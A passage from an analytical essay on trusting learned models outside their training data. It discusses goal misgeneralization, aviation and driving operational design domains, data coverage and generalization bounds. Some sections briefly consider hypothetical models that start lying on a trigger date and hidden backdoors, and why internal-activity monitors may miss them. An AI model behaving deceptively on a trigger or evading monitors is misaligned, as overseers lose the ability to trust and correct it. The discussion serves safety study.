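The more serious objection is that Arvan's argument would rule out all learning from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects the next one to be green. Likewise, a radiologist's record of 10,000 correctly read X-rays fits both "reads X-rays correctly" and "reads X-rays correctly until Friday". Hospitals are still right to employ her, so the existence of a rival rule can't be enough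 to make trust unreasonable.

The objection also applies to Arvan's own remedy. He thinks the only adequate way to get good behaviour from AI systems is the way we get it from people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But to deter a system, people need to predict how it will respond to threats, and they can only base that prediction on its past responses. Those responses are also consistent with a system that will stop responding to threats when it matters.

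1 January 2026 has passed, which rules out this version of the second rule but not the version with 2027 in it. Nobody takes that as a reason for more alarm each New Year, because nobody thought the two rules were equally likely. How likely each fitting rule is depends on the learner's inductive bias, not on how many rules fit, and people can study that bias by experiment. One forum writer describes an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. Before seeing how the agent behaved elsewhere, he correctly predicted that it would tend to go to that corner and search harder for cheese there. Someone who treated all the goals that fitted the training data as equally likely would have given that result almost no probability.

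Arvan could answer that we trust the radiologist partly because she is human, and we have long experience of how people generalise. We have much less experience of neural networks, and they can generalise in ways no radiologist would, as when Wollek and colleagues' classifier labelled knee images as lung disease. This is a good reason to give a network's test results less weight than a person's, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

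It also suggests that strange rules tied to a date, such as "lie from next January", are the wrong thing to worry about, because a preference for simplicity makes them unlikely. The same preference makes a simple unintended rule, such as "cloudy", likely. The agent that ran to the wall, the network that detected clouds (if it existed) and the classifier that found disease in knees had all learned simpler rules than the intended ones.

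### Parts that training had a use for

The forum thread about the factory robot opened with the more hopeful idea that a situation too unfamiliar for an agent to keep pursuing its intended goal may also be too unfamiliar for it to act intelligently. The agent would then fail by flailing about, which is fairly easy to notice and does limited harm. The person who suggested this also noted that it could be false if a network has parts that are good at particular tasks, because a situation that is new to the agent as a whole might be entirely familiar to those parts.

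Experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) support the doubt. The paper uses the game CoinRun to distinguish failures of capability from failures of goal. Changing the picture's contrast corrupts what the agent sees, so it plays badly. If the coin is moved instead, the agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal. Someone watching for incompetence would notice only the first failure.

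One participant in the thread flatly rejected the hopeful idea, but made a different claim that limits the argument from partial data. This person believes that any working machinery inside a network must have done something during training, and that in some sense it does the same thing afterwards. Training adjusts a weight according to how the adjustment would change the outputs on the training examples, so it could not have shaped a part that never affected those outputs. A network therefore doesn't gain arbitrary new abilities when given an unfamiliar input, and researchers who study its parts on ordinary data have some hope of predicting what those parts will do on other inputs.

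If this is right, it counts against Arvan's second rule. To start lying on a certain date, a network needs some part that checks the date and switches its behaviour, and if that switch made no difference in training, nothing in training would have favoured building it. The reasoning is weaker for language models, which have learned to keep track of dates and write dialogue for liars because both help them predict text, so the parts of the switch may already exist. The reasoning also doesn't cover backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that respond only to a specific trigger. The same participant saw very little hope of finding arbitrary backdoors before anyone had seen an example of the trigger.

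The claim helps detection less than it might seem to, because the same machinery can lead to a different goal, as the participant says and CoinRun shows. A monitor that looks for unusual internal activity may find nothing if every part is working as usual.

If a network's parts exist because they were useful in training, the same is true of any part that flags unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on chest X-rays doesn't need such a part during training. Wollek and colleagues created a need for one by adding non-chest images to the training set. A language model is in a better position because its training data includes many passages in which people remark that something is odd, ask what a question means or admit that they don't know. It has probably learned something from them that it can use to flag inputs. How far that extends to a kind of input nobody has written about depends,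 again, on how the model generalises.

Another participant's remaining worry was the order in which a model's abilities fail. A trained model relies on many regularities in its training data, and outside those data some of them fail at once while others hold for longer. Nothing guarantees that the regularities behind an agent's good behaviour, or behind its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, will hold as long as those behind its skills. A robot that stops noticing unfamiliar scenes while it is still skilled can do a lot of damage, whereas one that becomes clumsy first is a nuisance.

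The comparison with emeralds and radiologists refutes Arvan's conclusion that test results give no grounds for trust, but not Yudkowsky's narrower claim. Yudkowsky writes that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success if the training problems and the real ones differ even slightly in context. He doesn't regard this as unsolvable, but he thinks no quick patch will fix it. A detector can therefore be reliable even if no one can guarantee that it is. A hospital can measure how well its detector handles misfiled knee images by collecting 500 of them and counting the misses. It can't collect images of a disease that no doctor has described yet, so any confidence it has in the detector for such a disease comes from a judgement about how similar networks tend to generalise.

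## The case for defining legal inputs in advance, and the problem of coverage

Engineers who build bridges and aircraft write down the conditions in which a part has to work, test it in those conditions and tell people not to use it in others. Some of them want to treat learned models the same way. They would define the legal inputs before anyone used the model, and a check outside the model would compare each input with the definition, so that people would not have to depend on the model's own judgement.

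### A rod with a rating

David Manheim, who works on AI safety, explains the idea in a forum post with the example of a metal rod. A manufacturer might rate the rod to carry a certain weight for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Engineers can test all of this, and the rod fails if it bends too far under the rated load. It may pass in one temperature range and fail in another, and how much bending is acceptable depends on the machine it will go into. Engineers call this kind of testing verification, and it only makes sense if someone has first stated what the rod must do.

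Manheim says language models have no such specification. Nobody knows everything people will use them for, researchers keep finding new kinds of failure, and no document sets out what a model must never do or where people must not use it. Testers can check a model for known failings by trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), but Manheim doesn't think this makes the model safe. He calls a model unsafe unless its developer states what people can safely use it for, verifies it against a relevant standard and tells users not to use it for anything else.

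The same goes for flagging, because nobody can measure a model's recall without a definition of an illegal input.

Several commenters thought Manheim had gone too far. If two rods are identical, but one meets a written standard and no standard exists for the other, both will still hold the same weight. The lack of a standard therefore can't make the second rod unsafe, although it would be foolish to build a car with it. Another commenter pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no standard for a safe one.

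Manheim largely gave way on the wording. He said he was objecting to people who call a model safe without having said what would count as unsafe, and he offered a narrower version: nobody can claim that a system is safe in a particular way unless someone can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. The bear is not a counterexample to this version, because everyone knows what a bear attack is. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is about what people can know. A language model could, in principle, flag every dangerous input without any specification, but its developer couldn't show that it did.

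One commenter raised a different objection, that standards suit simple artefacts. A few numbers describe almost everything a rod will do, and people know in detail what a car is for, but they are still discovering uses for language models. The harms from these models have so many possible triggers and outcomes that searching for them may work better than describing them in advance. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and failed to make it do anything dangerous, which the commenter considered at least some evidence that doing so is hard.

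Manheim replied that cars are also very complex but still have clear safety standards. He added that even a vague description of what could go wrong would be an improvement. When someone said that industries with standards still drift into failure, he answered that this shows standards aren't enough, not that they're unnecessary.

The commenters are right that testers can learn something without a full specification, since testers recognise many harms when they see them. But their evidence is limited to what they thought of trying. The comparison with cars also doesn't quite answer the point about language models, because a car has a known job and a general chatbot doesn't. Another participant said that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe uses of them. If so, specifications should be written for particular uses. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters can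 state which letters, in which languages and up to what length. The company that trained the model can't do this for every future customer.

### A domain small enough to vouch for

For a machine that moves, the specification of legal inputs is called its operational design domain, or ODD. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list conditions that an aircraft's ODD might include, such as a range of altitudes, the lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographical boundary. One of their examples limits a system to daytime use between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock can check the time and an altimeter can check the altitude, both without the learned model. Fog is harder to check, because if software has to recognise it in the camera image, the check itself probably depends on a learned detector.

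One way to avoid this is to make the domain very small. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss self-driving cars, which need a model of their surroundings, including the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. Learned software builds this model from camera and lidar data. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can give strong assurance that the model is accurate, because the networks are opaque and testing covers only a small part of the situations a car could meet. A conventional program can check the car's planned actions, but only against the same model, so it inherits the model's mistakes.

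Their alternative is a guard that uses a much simpler source of information, such as automatic emergency braking. A radar detects an obstacle ahead, and equations for the vehicle's motion determine when to brake, whatever the obstacle is. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a device within what Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD, for instance "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

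They acknowledge that the brakes may come on unnecessarily, perhaps because the car has left the micro-ODD or because its main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle. The braking is also harsh in cases where slowing down a little earlier might have been enough. The device does not address other kinds of danger, and it can cause a rear-end collision.

To make emergency braking rarer, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a third system between the main system and the emergency one. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle system, the emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard. The middle system, which uses machine learning to build a different and perhaps simpler model of the road, might treat the object as a possible hazard early enough for the car to change lanes. Nobody can fully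 assure this system either, but it doesn't have to guarantee safety. It can reduce emergency braking if it tends to make different mistakes from the main system.

A car could also carry several emergency systems, such as one for highways and one for city traffic, and a selector to switch between them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the selector will need machine learning to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in, but they think this task is simple enough for ordinary testing to be adequate. That may be true of highways and city streets, which look very different. But a learned detector would still be deciding which written definition applies, and if it picked the wrong one, it could switch off the emergency system the car needed.

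Bloomfield and Rushby run into Manheim's problem with language models, because nobody can list the hazards without knowing where people will deploy the models. They see more hope in checking outputs for particular tasks. If a model writes a computer program, a separate tool can try to prove the program correct, and if the proof fails, the tool can sometimes produce a counterexample for the model to work on. A program that meets its specification is correct however strange the prompt was, but no such tool exists for checking a summary of a discharge letter.

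### What aviation regulators expect

Aviation regulators are trying to make this approach official for learned systems in general. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, advises other countries' authorities to ask where a system's intended domain ends and what people should not use the system for. It also suggests asking how the company will detect changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

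Most of the detailed guidance is still provisional. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the agency presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI and opened a consultation on it, which was to last three months according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of the concept paper, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In September 2026 the agency still described both documents as proposals. The 2024 paper also refers to an industry standard that a joint group from EUROCAE and SAE, two engineering standards bodies, was then working on. EASA planned to use the group's progress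 to fill in the details of how companies could comply.

On data, the 2024 paper's wording is demanding. As Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, quote it, the test data should provide "coverage of the whole ODD", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Coverage here means data coverage, the extent to which the data include every kind of input that will occur in use. (Statisticians also speak of conformal coverage, which is about how often a set of predictions contains the true answer.)

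Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset is representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they do in use, and complete if none are missing. If a certain kind of fog affects one landing in 10,000, a representative set of 12,000 landing images will contain about one image of it, far too few for testing. To make the set more complete, developers have to include this fog more often than pilots encounter it, which makes the set less representative. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a two-year research project that addressed both properties, along with rare "corner cases", and proposed a grid to help developers choose between methods.

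The written domain also determines which data developers collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper in the journal Aerospace, repeats EASA's requirement that the ODD should guide the selection and preparation of data. If nobody lists wildfire smoke as a condition, it may therefore be missing from the training data, the test data and the in-flight check, and the coverage figure will still look perfect.

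Torens and Gupta summarise the certification guidance on monitoring as two duties: to supervise the environmental conditions during operation, and to check whether they match the training distribution. The first means comparing instrument readings with written limits. For the second, engineers can look up how many training examples had the same light, altitude and rainfall. Neither check would catch something new in a scene that matches on every listed condition.

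### Forty conditions

Suppose a specification lists 40 conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, dusk, a crosswind and a wet runway. They can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. A billion examples, each with a different combination, would cover less than 0.1% of them. A 41st condition would double the number of combinations.

The problem may be less severe than this suggests, because a model might not need to see every full combination. Perhaps each of its failures depends on at most ten of the forty conditions. If each condition held half the time, independently of the rest, 40,000 random examples would almost certainly include every possible pattern for every set of ten conditions.

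Real conditions are often much rarer than that. Suppose several conditions each occur independently in one example in 1,000. A billion examples will contain about 1,000 with a given pair of conditions, about one with a given three, and probably none with a given four. Developers can simulate the rare combinations, but only for conditions they have listed.

Stefani and colleagues, also at the German Aerospace Center, ran into this with a far shorter list. They studied VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five quantities describe each encounter, and the researchers divided each one into intervals:

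| Quantity | Range | Number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous instruction to the pilot | 9 possibilities | 9 |

These multiply to 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by no longer distinguishing between previous instructions and by treating the other aircraft's vertical speed as a single value, since that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. They counted a combination as covered if at least one data point fell into it. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work covered 6,455 combinations, or 3.4%. The data were plentiful, at about 300 rows per covered combination, but lacked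 variety.

They then removed encounters they judged could not end in a near-collision. An aircraft climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute moves about 53 feet each second. If the other aircraft stays level, the two can come within 100 feet vertically in t seconds only if their heights differ by no more than 100 + 53t feet at the start. With ten seconds left, this rules out height differences above about 630 feet. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations that remained, or 2.6%.

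Nobody had collected these data with coverage in mind, so the low figure shouldn't be used to judge VerticalCAS. The method is more useful than a vague promise to test widely because it also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can then simulate until none are left.

Stefani and colleagues say the reduction discards no combination that matters for safety. This depends on the other aircraft flying level, which real aircraft don't always do. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the system's own advice won't bring them back together. As the researchers stress, covering a combination shows only that someone tested it once. It doesn't show that the system gave the right answer there, or would do so for a slightly different height within the same interval.

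### Filling in the lakes

People who expect capable models to cope with new inputs can reasonably reply to the counting argument that broader training data leave fewer and smaller gaps. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes this case by comparing the training data to an island, an analogy its author used in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain. Inputs unlike the training data are in the surrounding water, and how well a network handles one depends on how far out it is and in which direction.

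The laboratory was training a network to recognise objects, including forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is close to the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from behind and seen from below through a glass table, is far from it. If the network has learned from forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between the training examples, with data on most sides. A fork with six tines resembles the training forks in material, shape and lighting, but it falls outside their range in one important respect, the number of tines.

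Developers can fill in lakes and bays by adding examples. They can also vary things that shouldn't matter. The post cites a 2016 project on indoor flight that varied the wall colours, lighting and furniture in its simulations. This variation greatly improved how well the training carried over to the real world.

This second kind of variety weakens the counting argument. Each yes/no condition that a model correctly learns to ignore halves the number of combinations that matter. If it can ignore 20 of the 40, about a million combinations remain, and a billion examples could cover each one many times. But someone has to establish that the model does ignore those 20 and that none of them matters.

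The size of a gap in coverage also depends on how coverage is measured. Stefani and colleagues discuss one method that draws a convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the data, and counts everything inside as covered. On the island, this method would count the lake and most of the bay as dry land.

The post leaves open how much broader training would help. New examples are costly, so developers would probably add only a few for each new kind of input. Someone would also have to decide whether a two-tined fork is a fork before adding it to the training set. Developers would therefore still have to define things in advance, although they could do it one example at a time. The inputs still missing from the training data would also tend to be those that no one thought of, which a detector would most need to catch.

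### Provable safety, modulo assumptions

In another post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, Manheim considered how much a written specification can guarantee if the list of conditions is never complete. The post led to an exchange with the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich.

Manheim wanted to show that proofs of safety can be useful in the physical world if the claim is narrow enough. The bottom layer of his plan is a small core of software that programmers have proved free of certain faults, such as deadlocks. The next layer is the sensors, whose failure rates engineers can estimate by standard methods. Above the sensors is a set of safe-driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out these rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they wanted minimal safety requirements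 for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. An unverified neural network could still do the driving, but a simpler, formally verified program would block any action that broke the rules.

The guarantee is that the car will not cause accidents, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will never be in one. It holds if the sensor data are correct, other drivers obey the law and nobody jumps out in front of the car. Manheim accepts that every proof of this kind depends on a model of the world. For example, a proof can show that the car won't crash in a given situation if Newton's physics is true, but it assumes the physics rather than proving it.

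Dietterich replied that this was the standard approach in safety engineering, which works well for known hazards. It traditionally deals with the failure rates of parts such as brakes and landing gear, and he thought it would be hard to extend to perception. A car has to estimate how uncertain it is about what its cameras show, so that it can drive more cautiously when uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers this problem solved for ordinary noise in familiar conditions, but not for things the car has never encountered. Detecting those requires an internal representation that separates them from familiar things, and he believes no one can guarantee that a learned representation will do this. Developers can at best make sure the representation captures all the variation they know about, and he suggested large, broadly trained vision models as a practical way to do that.

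He had a similar worry about prediction. Besides other cars, the software has to anticipate toddlers, dogs, deer and kangaroos, and people riding kinds of vehicle that weren't on sale when the software was written. He concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would need a perfect estimate of the system's own ignorance, which is impossible.

Dietterich also recommended the work of Nancy Leveson, who treats safety in complex systems as something an organisation has to maintain after deployment, by looking for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. Novel situations can undermine this work, but Dietterich thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts, along with layoffs and turnover among the staff who do it.

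Manheim agreed that safety in an open world can't be proved in general, but he denied that this affects the narrow task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. He compared the task to software security, where programmers can prove that code is free of certain technical flaws even though an attacker may still trick an employee into giving away a password. The proof is still worth having, and insisting that programmers first solve the problem of trickery with the same kind of proof would delay work they can do now.

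Dietterich then suggested a new name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "setting aside". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how much they could reduce them. Manheim liked this and renamed his post. A third participant strongly agreed with the idea but found the phrase neither short nor catchy, and liked "guarantee" as a substitute.

Other readers objected. One pointed out that a car could follow all the rules with perfect sensors and still crash, because the road was slippery or the software had misread its layout. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If a wet surface halves its braking, it needs 150 metres, and a proof based on the first figure no longer applies. Manheim answered that safety engineers already analyse braking and weather.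 Another reader expected that a program allowing only actions backed by a proof would stop the car from driving well.

Manheim is right that a conditional guarantee can be valuable, and Dietterich's objection doesn't refute this. But one condition is that the car has correctly identified what is on the road, which is in doubt when the object is unfamiliar. Emergency braking relies on a weaker assumption, that the radar will detect an obstacle whatever it is, but it can only respond by braking.

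## Measured error and proven bounds

Yudkowsky's warning that past success guarantees nothing applies when the new problems differ from the old ones, but statisticians can offer a guarantee if the problems are alike. Exactly what it covers matters, because a hospital that trusts a detector will normally do so because of a test score.

### No mistakes in 10,000 tests

A model's true risk, also called its generalisation error, is its average loss over the whole distribution that its inputs come from:

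R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where y is the correct answer for x and ℓ is the loss. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the true risk is the probability that the model gets the next input wrong. Nobody can calculate it, because that would take an endless supply of labelled examples. Developers calculate the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss on the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

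The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on a set of examples and its error on the population they came from. The gap can be large on the training examples, because training chose the weights to suit them. Dive into Deep Learning compares this to a student who memorises last year's exam and then struggles with new questions. The model is already fixed when it is tested on examples that the developers held back, so measuring its error on them is like polling a random sample of a population.

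Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, starts from the fact that a model with error rate ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images. Solving (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.0003. A model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so 0.0003 is a 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate.

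An error rate of 0.0003 would still mean 300,000 mistakes in a billion uses. The model may make none, but the test can't distinguish the two cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, the developers would need about three billion tests without a mistake. The same calculation applies to detectors. If a hospital collects 500 misfiled knee images and its detector flags them all, it can be 95% confident that the detector misses at most 0.6% of such images.

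These upper bounds depend on how the test was run. Ten thousand images from 200 patients provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent images. Developers also have to use the test set only once. If they try 1,000 models that each have a true error rate of 0.0003 on 10,000 independent images, about 50 will get a perfect score by luck, so a perfect score proves little about the model they pick. According to the textbook, people seldom discard a test set after one use, and someone who has overfitted to it may have no way to find out.

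Most importantly, the ceiling holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose that next year 1% of the hospital's images come from a new scanner, and the classifier gets half of those wrong. Its error rate is then at least 0.5%, about 17 times the ceiling, even though the test and the arithmetic were correct.

### Ceilings for every model at once

Statisticians can allow for lucky models by counting them. If developers choose from a set H of |H| models, the chance that at least one model with an error rate above ε gets all m examples right is no more than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives a ceiling that holds for every perfect scorer in the set, with probability 1 − δ:

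ε ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.001, about three times the ceiling for a single model. But the examples can now be the training examples, because the ceiling holds for whichever of the models training produces. A developer could then prove a ceiling for new inputs without holding back any data.

But |H| is enormous for a neural network. A fairly small network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a ceiling of about 730 on the error rate. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

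Many settings produce the same outputs, so instead of counting settings, theorists use finer measures of what a class of models can do. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible labelling is matched by some model in the class. Rademacher complexity measures how closely models in the class can fit labels assigned by coin toss. If a class can't fit random labels, a good fit to real ones is evidence that the model has found a pattern.

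Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this directly. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one and trained the usual networks on the result. These are the figures for one of them, a version of Google's Inception network:

| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
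|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly with no change to the training settings. Networks also fitted images of random noise. On about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95% of the random labels.

If a ceiling on the error rate depends only on the network's design, the number of training images and the training score, it must be the same for both rows of the table, because all three are identical. It has to hold for the second row, where the error rate is 90%, so it can't be lower than 90% for the first row either, even though the network there is right most of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain why large networks work.

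*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that training succeeded on random labels, which it should not have done if it only ever reached simple networks. The network that learned from true labels may still be simple, but researchers have to examine that particular network to show this.

### Ceilings for one compressed model

Researchers can bound a network's error by measuring how short a description of the network they can write. There are at most 2ᶜ descriptions of C bits, so a model with a short description belongs to a small set, and C × ln 2 can replace ln |H| in the bound, where |H| is the number of possible models. The method belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that reads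 handwritten digits. Lotfi and colleagues did the same in 2024 for Meta's large language model LLaMA2, but only after reducing each weight to 2 bits. Their bound covers the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

A non-vacuous bound, meaning one that beats guessing, can still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives ceilings on the loss of two language models, in bits per word fragment. GPT-2 Small has a measured loss of 7.37 and a ceiling of 14.84, while guessing every fragment with equal probability would score 15.62. The measured loss corresponds to giving the right fragment a probability of about 1 in 165, and the ceiling to about 1 in 29,000. For the newer Gemma-2B, the measured loss is 6.43, the ceiling 13.60 and the guessing score 17.97. With a smaller calibration set, the ceiling for GPT-2 Small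 rose to 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

The best recent figures for language models concern a narrower problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that practise on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They take the original model as given and describe only the change that this practice makes to it. If the change takes C bits to write down, there are m practice problems and the researchers sample many answers to each, then with probability 1 − δ the true accuracy is at least about

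measured accuracy − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With 10,000 problems and δ = 0.05, a change of 100 bits adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound. A change of a million bits adds nearly 590, which makes the bound useless.

The researchers therefore had to make the change tiny. They first trained a teacher model without this limit, which the theorem permits because it applies however the final model is produced. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, potentially as few as one, and rounded those numbers. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and the proven lower bounds are within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. This is a large improvement on the GPT-2 result. However, the guarantee applies to the compressed student, and a company might prefer to sell the teacher.

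Developers can also choose the wording of an instruction. They might try many versions of "flag anything unusual" on 500 labelled examples and keep the best. An instruction of twenty word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify, and the same kind of formula then puts the bound 48 percentage points above the measured error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces this gap with an informative prior, which in effect gives sensible wordings shorter descriptions than gibberish.

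For a practical decision, a held-out test is usually better than any of these bounds. Ten thousand fresh problems would be enough to estimate a fixed model's accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points at the same level of confidence, and the test would work for the teacher as well as the student. The bounds are more valuable as evidence that a huge model can learn something compact. They also share the test's main limitation, which is that the new problems must come from the same distribution as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to a different distribution, but the extension needs labelled examples from it. The compression term then disappears, leaving an ordinary test on the new data.

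### When the inputs change

Theorists have also looked for a guarantee that survives a change of distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that learns from a source distribution S and then has to work on a target distribution T. They prove that, apart from an allowance for sampling error,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

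Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the source and ε_T(h) its error rate on the target. The distance d is defined by comparing how often two classifiers of the same type as h disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of this type does well on both, and there is little hope of finding a good one from source data alone.

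| Term | What it takes to estimate it | Available before the new images arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled old images | Yes |
| Distance | Unlabelled old and new images | No |
| λ | Labelled old and new images | No |

Suppose the hospital's classifier has a source error of 2%, and ½ d for the new scanner is 5%. The upper bound on the error rate is then 8% if λ is 1% and 37% if λ is 30%, and the unlabelled images can't show which value of λ is right. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind inevitably contain such a "nonestimable term". *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a measure of how far the correct labels differ between source and target. This measure is easier to interpret, but estimating it also requires labels from the target.

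λ can be large even when the images haven't changed at all. Imagine that cardiologists lower the threshold at which they call a heart enlarged, and that this alters the correct label for a tenth of the X-rays. The distance is zero, but no classifier can satisfy both the old labels and the new ones, so λ is at least 10%. A detector that looks only at images has nothing to detect.

The distance term has the opposite fault. One can estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, and if that classifier does no better than chance, the distance is small. But a new scanner might leave a faint mark in the corner of every image. A network that can detect the mark will separate old images from new ones perfectly. This raises ½ d to 1 and makes the bound vacuous, even if the diagnoses are as good as ever. A more capable type of network can detect more such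 differences, so its distance term tends to be larger, although λ tends to be smaller.

Ben-David and colleagues give an upper bound on a classifier's error, and the classifier may do much better on the new scanner than the bound suggests. The bound matters to the dispute about flagging because a detector is also a classifier, so proving a limit on its errors on next year's inputs requires information that only those inputs can supply.

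### A perfect score and a wrong boundary

Even when the distribution stays the same, a model can pass a very large test without having learned the right rule. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a problem simple enough to check by algebra. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network must classify each point by the sphere it is on, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

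One of their networks had a form for which they could write down the boundary it had learned. After a rotation of the axes, it places a point z on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

and on the outer sphere otherwise. The boundary is a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. It separates the two spheres perfectly only if every one of the 500 α's lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. The researchers trained the network on a million points and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors. Yet 325 of the 500 α's were outside the permitted range.

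The errors in the α's cancel out. A random point on the inner sphere has a little of its length along every axis, so the sum comes to roughly the average of the α's. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 for the inner sphere and 1.35 for the outer one, and the network is right both times. But take a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along one axis, where α is 1.2. The sum is 1.2 and the network puts the point on the wrong sphere. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, and the researchers estimated the error rate at 10⁻²⁰. (A plot in the same paper has 394 wrong α's and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, apparently from another training run.)

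The test result was therefore correct. Twenty million points without an error put the error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence, and 10⁻²⁰ is far below that limit. A wrong boundary matters when inputs are not chosen at random, such as when an attacker picks them or a program searches for the inputs that score best. A more conventional network also made no errors on 20 million random points, but the researchers found some by moving points along the sphere in small steps to search for them. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while 10,000 random points were all at least 1.25 apart.

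Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, on this dataset, even rare errors must be close to most points. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in 10 million raises this limit only to about 0.23. When the researchers trained a network that started with a perfect boundary, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors. This can happen because training minimizes average loss, which can be lower for a slightly warped boundary than for a perfect one.

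Such errors can sometimes be avoided. The same kind of network learned a perfect boundary when it was trained on 50 million points instead of one million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data to classify the spheres almost perfectly, including points that an attacker has altered. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), later theorists proved that errors near most inputs are inevitable for some kinds of data but avoidable when each class occupies a small enough region.

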